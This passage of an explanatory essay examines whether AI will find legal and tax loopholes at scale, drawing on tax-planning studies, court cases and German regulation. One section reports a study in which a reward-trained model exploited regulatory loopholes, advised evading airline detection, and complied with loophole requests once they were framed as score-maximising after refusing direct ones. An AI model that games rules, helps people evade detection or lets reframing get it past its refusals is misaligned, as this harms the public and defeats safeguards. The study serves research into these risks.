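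A planning program then builds corporate groups. It starts with an American company that owns a patent, and at each step it can add a subsidiary in a country, transfer the patent or license it. Sales in each country are fixed, for example at $700 million in the United States and $30 million in Ireland. The program calculates each group's tax bill and the profit left after setup costs.

Every group that operates in all the countries makes the same sales, so without tax loopholes they should all keep roughly the same profit. But when the researchers ranked the groups by profit, the curve dropped in sharp steps, and the groups at the top used two provisions of Dutch tax law far more often than the rest. Another program searched for what the most profitable groups had in common and found the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses a patent to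 a Dutch company, which licenses it to the other companies.

The researchers knew the answer in advance and had chosen the laws that make the scheme possible. Their result shows that a planner can find a loophole in a small, accurate model of the law. Building such a model for a whole tax code is harder. They call using language models to translate legal rules the "main bottleneck", because even the larger language models they tried weren't good enough. Schneier's 2021 obstacle therefore still applies when someone wants a calculation instead of a plausible reading.

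Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher at Yale, is more hopeful about logic tools. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro 2026) describes a class he taught with the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac on theorem provers and model checkers. A theorem prover establishes whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. A model checker explores the states a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement. Microsoft used a model checker to catch faults in device drivers, the software that connects Windows to printers and other hardware, before they could crash people's computers. For a tax code, the requirement might be that every company is resident for tax somewhere, and any sequence of legal steps that breaks it is a possible loophole.

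Shapiro's company translates the rules on certain employee benefit plans into logic and uses a theorem prover to work out what they require. *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of course notes on an interview with him, describes how the same methods could help people get around rules. His example is the clothing retailer J.Crew, which used the wording of its own loan documents to disadvantage its creditors. People found that loophole by reading closely, and Shapiro expects AI to make such searches much faster.

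He also warns against using formal logic where the law relies on open standards, such as negligence or due process, because the result would look more precise than it is. Even sound logic can be too complicated for a person to follow, as TalksOnLaw's *Law as Code* (2026) notes in its summary of an interview with Shapiro. A taxpayer would struggle to defend a scheme in court if it rested on a proof that no judge could follow.

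### Loopholes found by chasing a score

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used a simulator instead of an expert. They built 72 miniature rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with loopholes that people had found and authorities later closed. The researchers removed those fixes and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, to score as highly as possible under the old rules, without ever telling it to look for loopholes.

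In each round the model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote several plans in ordinary language. A second model translated each plan into actions, then simulated and scored the outcome. The score determined the reward in training. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a patch to the rules and continued. At the end they counted how many of the real patches matched a weakness the model had exploited.

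The model averaged 61.25%, and four other models trained in the same way reached between 46% and 52%. One of the rule systems came from the Hatch–Waxman Act, the US law on generic drugs, which used to let a brand-name manufacturer delay a cheaper competitor with repeated 30-month stays. In 2003, Congress limited manufacturers to a single stay. The model exploited the repeated stays early in its training, and later found tactics that Congress has so far only discussed banning.

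Training accounts for only part of this result, since the untrained model matched 53.75% of the real patches when given the same number of attempts. The researchers had collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may well have read about many of them. To test it on unfamiliar material, they also planted loopholes in 20 invented rule systems and rewrote those systems as 20 fictional worlds. The trained model found about 52% of these loopholes, while the untrained one found 44% in the invented systems and 61% in the fictional worlds.

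These rates are far higher than those on Sadler and Sherburn's puzzles, but Liu and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's many plans included the loophole, whereas Sadler and Sherburn scored every attempt. The planted loopholes were also meant to be discoverable, and they appeared in short descriptions of rules instead of technical legislation.

Some of the winning plans aren't hacks in Schneier's sense. In a simulation of airline ticketing, the model recommended buying a cheap connecting flight and getting off at the stopover. It also advised travellers to keep their frequent flyer accounts off such bookings, which would help them avoid being caught breaking the airline's terms.

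The study is more informative about how people might get a model to find loopholes. The models often refused when the researchers asked directly for weaknesses in the rules, but almost never when the same task was framed as earning the highest score. A safeguard that screens for suspicious requests would therefore miss a company's request for the best result the rules allow.

### Void rules in Germany

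The clearest and most easily checked examples from law currently in force come from *Legal exploits may emerge at scale* (Ringe and Folkerts, 2026), which used language models to look for invalid provisions in German regulations. Germany's parliament often passes a statute that leaves the details to the government, which then issues a regulation. Article 80(1) of the constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provision that authorises it. Any part of the regulation that the cited provision doesn't cover is void.

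One of Ringe and Folkerts's cases concerns the regulation that lists occupational diseases for accident insurance. A council of medical experts advises the labour ministry on which diseases to add. In July 2026 the government amended the regulation to make the council's working papers confidential, even after its deliberations have ended. The amendment cites section 9(1) of the relevant statute, which empowers the government to designate diseases. But the power to regulate the council's organisation is in section 9(1a), which the amendment doesn't cite. They conclude that the confidentiality rule "may be void".

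The government could argue that citing subsection (1) was enough, because subsection (1a) requires it to settle the council's organisation "in the regulation under subsection 1". As far as Ringe and Folkerts know, nobody had recorded the flaw before, so they knew of no court ruling on it.

In Schneier's terms, the mistake is a bug unless someone can gain from it. A worker whose illness isn't on the list might want to see why the experts left it out, and an industry facing new claims might want to read the experts' doubts. Either would still need a legal right to the papers, and Germany's freedom of information law has separate exceptions for official deliberations. The flaw is also not a legal zero-day, because it disrupts very little and the government could reissue the amendment with the right citation.

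The same kind of mistake can matter much more elsewhere. In 2020 German states stopped applying new driving bans for speeding because the regulation that introduced them did not cite one of the provisions it depended on. Drivers who would have lost their licences kept them. People found that error without AI, but Ringe and Folkerts use their method to look for errors of this kind.

They report finding "a substantial number" of vulnerabilities and publish only those they believe would do no serious harm. The published examples therefore don't show how valuable the unpublished ones are. It would also help to know how many of the models' suggestions were wrong, although false alarms matter little when a lawyer can check a citation in minutes.

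### From a flaw to a profit

Schneier expected AI to find new hacks in finance first. The published evidence is mostly about tax and regulation, although Liu and colleagues included some financial rules, such as the one on share trading by company insiders. None of these studies records a trader or taxpayer making money from a loophole that AI discovered. This is only weak evidence against Schneier, because anyone who had such a loophole would want to keep it secret. Blair-Stanek and colleagues are withholding 31 of their 36 schemes from the public, partly so that nobody uses them to build tools for avoiding tax.

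Success with German citations also does not imply that AI can devise a tax shelter. A model that looks for missing citations can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Finding a flaw that someone has hidden in a statute requires following a definition through to its consequences, which the models of 2025 rarely managed. A profitable scheme also needs willing partners and an argument that will stand up to a hostile tax authority, and none of these studies tested an AI system's scheme against these requirements.

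Schneier's argument holds only if AI can find loopholes without relying on scarce human experts. Language models have made it easy to propose loopholes, but it still takes an expert to tell the good proposals from the bad, unless the flaw is as simple as a missing citation. A company that can't tell them apart risks having to pay the tax it tried to avoid, with interest.

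## Whether courts, lawmakers and regulators could cope

Even if AI learns to find loopholes in bulk, courts can still reject each scheme and legislatures can still change the law. Schneier's conclusion follows only if AI finds loopholes faster than courts and legislatures can close them.

### Judges can refuse a result that fits the words

Unlike a computer, which runs whatever program it receives, a judge can decide that a statute doesn't cover a transaction that meets every one of its conditions. The classic American example is *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 1935.

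Evelyn Gregory owned all of a company called United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply handed her the shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. In September 1928 she took a longer route:

1. On 18 September she set up a new company, Averill.
2. On 21 September United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
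3. On 24 September she dissolved Averill and received the Monitor shares.
4. She sold them for $133,333.33.

The statute let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization". Its definition of that term included a transfer of assets to a company that the same shareholders then controlled, and the second step fitted it exactly. Gregory subtracted $57,325.45 as the cost of the shares and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. She owed about $9,500 at the 12.5% rate for long-term gains. If the full $133,333.33 had been taxed as a dividend, the tax could have approached $26,700 at the top rate of 20%.

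The Board of Tax Appeals sided with Gregory, reasoning that Congress had drafted the provision in such detail that it must have meant what it wrote. The Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted that people may lower their taxes by any means the law permits, but said that approving this scheme would be "to exalt artifice above reality", because Averill had no business purpose and had existed only to pass the shares to its owner.

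Gregory's scheme was a hack by Schneier's definition, and the Court patched it without changing the statute. A software patch usually fixes one flaw, but the reasoning in *Gregory* also applies to schemes nobody has thought of yet, including any an AI might find.

In 2010 Congress wrote a version of this reasoning, the economic substance doctrine, into the tax code. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The common trust fund scheme that o1-preview devised is an obvious target for the doctrine, because the taxpayer claims a loss on a bet that broke even.

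A taxpayer who fails this test owes the tax plus a penalty of 20%, or 40% if the return didn't adequately disclose the transaction. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's opinion is no defence. But the penalty deters people only if the IRS is likely to catch them. Suppose an undisclosed scheme saves $1 million, and *p* is the probability that the IRS both notices it and wins. The expected gain is (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − *p* × $400,000, which is positive whenever *p* is below about 71%. If the IRS challenges one such scheme in four, a taxpayer gains $650,000 on average even from a scheme that every court would reject, leaving aside interest, fees and the heavier penalties for fraud.

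If AI multiplies tax schemes and the number of auditors stays the same, the IRS can examine a smaller share of them, and *p* falls without any change in the law. AI may also deprive the IRS of warnings. US law requires advisers who earn enough from certain kinds of scheme to report them, but a taxpayer who got the idea from a chatbot has no such adviser, so only the taxpayer is left to report it.

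Courts are also slow. The Supreme Court ruled more than six years after Gregory's sale. Congress had already removed the provision she used, in 1934, but this also ended tax-free treatment for companies splitting up for ordinary business reasons. Congress did not restore that treatment until 1951.

Canada shows how far judges will go when they are explicitly instructed to look beyond a law's wording. Its general anti-avoidance rule, in force since 1988, lets the tax authority cancel a tax benefit if the taxpayer arranged a transaction mainly to obtain it and the result abuses the purpose of the law. In 1996 Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, bought a fleet of trailers for $120 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leased them back to the seller. It took on little financial risk, but as the owner it could deduct the trailers' depreciation from its other leasing income.

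In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada let the deductions stand. Parliament had based depreciation on what a buyer pays, not on the risk the buyer takes, so the judges found that the deal had not clearly abused the law's purpose. They said tax law needs "consistency, predictability and fairness", and that the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear. Parliament strengthened the anti-avoidance rule in 2024 and added a penalty.

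If judges could cancel any tax saving they disliked, nobody could plan a business, so they have to leave some clever literal readings alone. They have even less freedom in criminal law, because stretching a statute to cover conduct it doesn't mention would punish people without warning. In the German citation cases, the flaw is in the government's own regulation, and the constitution's formal rule counts against the government. Ringe and Folkerts grant that courts absorb most exploits through interpretation, but worry that courts have managed this partly because few exploits ever surfaced.

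### Does vagueness help the attacker or the defender?

In 2021 Schneier said that flexible norms leave more room for loopholes, but also that ambiguity is "a near-term security defense against AI hacking". *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (Schneier on Security, 2022), a report of one of his talks, says AI could overcome that defence. Language models largely have, because they can read vague text.

But vagueness also protects the law because even an AI system that understands a vague standard perfectly may not know what a judge will decide. A taxpayer can tell in advance how a precise rule will apply, whereas a standard such as "substantial purpose" gives the taxpayer only an argument, which a judge later accepts or rejects.

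This also explains most of the conflict between Schneier's two claims. Vague norms are easy to exploit when nobody has the authority to rule on them, but exploiting them is risky when a judge has the last word. Courts don't rule on many of the customs a legislature depends on, so a politician who breaks one can offer his own interpretation of it unchallenged by any judge.

The uncertainty created by a vague standard also affects honest taxpayers, who may give up transactions that the legislature wanted to encourage. The protection it offers would weaken if AI became good at predicting how courts rule, since a company could then submit only the schemes likely to win. A vague standard also gives every litigant something to argue about, which is a bigger problem when software can write the argument in seconds.

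### Scanning bills before they pass

Schneier expects that "defense will prevail in the end". A software company can run a flaw-finding AI on its own code before releasing it, and he thinks lawmakers, watchdog groups or newspapers could do the same with a bill. In his view, the transition would still be dangerous because all the old laws would remain in force, with their flaws.

There is a good case that lawmakers could cope. Congress passed the 2017 tax act in such a hurry that parts of the text were handwritten, and no legislator had time to check it. A language model could have read it in minutes. Lawmakers also have an advantage over software companies, because they can change tax law retroactively and take away what someone has already gained.

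Congress did this in the 1980s. A tax act of October 1986 let an estate deduct half the proceeds from selling a company's shares to that company's employee stock plan. Congress had forgotten to require the dead person to have owned the shares. In December 1986 an executor named Jerry Carlton used an estate's money to buy $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI, and two days later sold them to MCI's employee plan for $10.6 million. The estate lost $631,000 on the trade but cut its tax bill by about $2.5 million.

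The IRS announced in January 1987 that it would not allow such deductions. That December Congress amended the statute retroactively. Officials had expected the deduction to cost $300 million over five years, but it now seemed that it could cost up to $7 billion. Unlike a software patch, the retroactive amendment could recover money lost before the fix, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Carlton* in 1994.

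Calls for governments to use AI in this way grew in 2026. Ringe and Folkerts want lawmakers to "significantly harden the process of legislation", for example with advanced AI. In September, the lawyers' group of the CSU, Bavaria's governing party, called for AI assistants in the courts and the civil service, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung. The group's chairman, Winfried Bausback, warned against letting the courts and civil service fall far behind law firms and companies.

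Some governments have begun using AI to draft or review laws and regulations. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws, mainly to speed up legislation. In July 2025 Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of the state's regulations to find conflicts with statutes and redundant requirements. The review resembles the search Ringe and Folkerts carried out, but its aim was to cut regulation. An essay by Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, listed on Schneier on Security, describes the use of AI to help write a new constitution for the US Virgin Islands. None of these projects set out to search draft laws for loopholes as a tax adviser would.

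A scan might also miss the most valuable loopholes. The Double Irish came from a mismatch between Irish and American law, so checking an Irish bill on its own would not have revealed it.

A flaw can take years to fix even when everyone knows about it. Schneier's example is the mistake in the 2017 tax act that raised taxes on military families' death benefits, which he wrongly said was still there almost four years later. Congress corrected it in December 2019, as part of a large spending package, and let families recover the extra tax for 2018 and 2019. No one defended the mistake, but fixing it took two years. Ireland announced the end of the Double Irish in October 2014 but let companies already using it continue until the end of 2020.

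Lawmakers sometimes don't want to fix a loophole. The 2017 act also gave a special tax break to oil and gas investment partnerships, which Schneier attributes to lobbying. Its sponsors would have learned nothing new from a scan that flagged it. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* adds that many loopholes survive because officials neither block nor approve them. People come to rely on these loopholes and start lobbying, and the IRS or Congress may then even legalize them after the fact.

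AI could also help lobbyists with this work. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a March 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review, Schneier and Sanders discussed "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small changes to a bill that serve a narrow interest. Such a change might adjust a definition or a date, and few readers could tell whom it benefits. McKay studied 564 amendments to the US health care reform of 2009, along with the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. She found that lobbyists' comments appeared as amendments, and that an amendment was more likely to pass if its supporters had given money to senators on the committee.

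Schneier and Sanders argued that AI could look for the smallest change to a legislative text that would bring a client the largest benefit, and then help plan the lobbying for it. The same search that helps legislators find a harmful clause can help lobbyists choose which clause to insert. Legislators have the harder task, because they have to check every amendment to catch the one a lobbyist needs. But a good scanner could at least help them work out who would pay less because of each amendment, which few have the staff to do now.

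Schneier and Sanders are more hopeful in their book *Rewiring Democracy* (MIT Press, October 2025). Legislators often depend on lobbyists for expertise and finished text. *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (Schneier, 2026) says that AI could help legislators write laws and "reduce their dependency on lobbyists", and that there are already real examples. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) says the result depends on how societies build AI into their institutions. A post on Schneier on Security (2025) applies this to judges, saying that they may choose AI tools for themselves but that a single product from a large technology company shouldn't dominate the courts.

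The book treats lawmakers' lack of capacity as a problem that AI can reduce. But Schneier wrote in 2021 that complex systems with many rules are especially easy to hack, and AI's help doesn't remove that difficulty. If AI makes long, detailed laws easier to draft, legislatures may write more of them, and the scanners will have more to check.

### Who would use the loopholes

Schneier expects AI hacking to serve people who already have power. He wrote in 2021 that when an AI finds a new tax loophole, it will be because some wealthy person wants to pay less tax. On his blog, Schneier on Security, he grants that many of the AI's ideas won't work, but he expects lawyers and accountants to pick out the good ones, find arguments to justify them, and sell them to rich clients. That fits the evidence on tax schemes, where ideas were easy to propose but still took an expert to check.

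Others think that cheap legal advice from AI will help people who could never afford it before. The weekly review *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* reports that the writer Patrick McKenzie finds language models very good at comparing all the legal ways to file a tax return and choosing the cheapest, a task on which accountants have a mixed record. Most of this isn't hacking, but the same tool could recommend a real loophole to millions of people at once.

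A loophole that millions of people use may not last long. The IRS responded within days to the homeowners who prepaid their property taxes, and Congress moved against Carlton's deduction once its likely cost reached the billions. The Double Irish, which only large multinationals could use, lasted far longer. The comparison is rough, because the IRS could deal with the homeowners just by making an announcement. Still, it suggests that loopholes are most likely to survive when they benefit a few people with good lawyers, as Schneier fears.

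Wider access creates a different problem, which German courts have already encountered. The social courts hear disputes about welfare benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants there pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer, so until recently the main obstacle to suing was the effort of writing the claim. ntv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (August 2026) named AI as one reason for a surge in cases in Bavaria. The OECD's *AI-Generated Legal Advice Overwhelms Bavarian Social Courts*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, blames tools that get social law wrong and produce unsound claims.

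Similar reports came from other parts of Germany. Urgent cases rose by almost 60% in Baden-Württemberg, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW*, and more than doubled at a social court in the north, according to ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026). The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026), published in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that the surge could block the justice system.

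AI is probably only part of the explanation. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, quotes national figures from welfare and lawyers' groups on disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay benefits to people out of work. From January to July 2026, formal objections rose by 31% compared with the same months of 2025, lawsuits by 19% and urgent court applications by 125%. One of these groups says that jobcentres have become much harsher, which would lead to more disputes even without AI. Abendzeitung's *Gerichtspräsidentin* (2026) notes that Bavaria's social courts have complained of heavy caseloads for years.

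In 2025 about a third of completed lawsuits against jobcentres led to a full or partial correction, so not all the claims are hopeless. If AI helps more people challenge wrong decisions, the courts are doing their job, even if they need more judges. None of this is hacking in Schneier's sense, because the legislature created these courts for people to use.

It does bear on his thesis, though, because the best defence against loopholes is a judge with enough time to recognise them. Social courts don't hear tax cases, but other courts report the same pressure. A Munich lawyer told the CSU group that courts now receive filings of hundreds of pages in simple civil cases. The group wants limits on abusive filings as well as AI assistants. Bettina Mielke, the president of the regional court in Ingolstadt, supports using AI in the courts but says that under the constitution it can never replace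 a human judge's decision.

DoNotPay, the parking ticket service Schneier used in 2021 to illustrate scale, grew into a subscription service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving its customers. DoNotPay had claimed that one feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the commission said it didn't work.

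DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal services. The final order, issued early in 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence, but doesn't close the company down. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's work and had no lawyers of its own to check the quality. Schneier expects wealthy clients to pay for that check.
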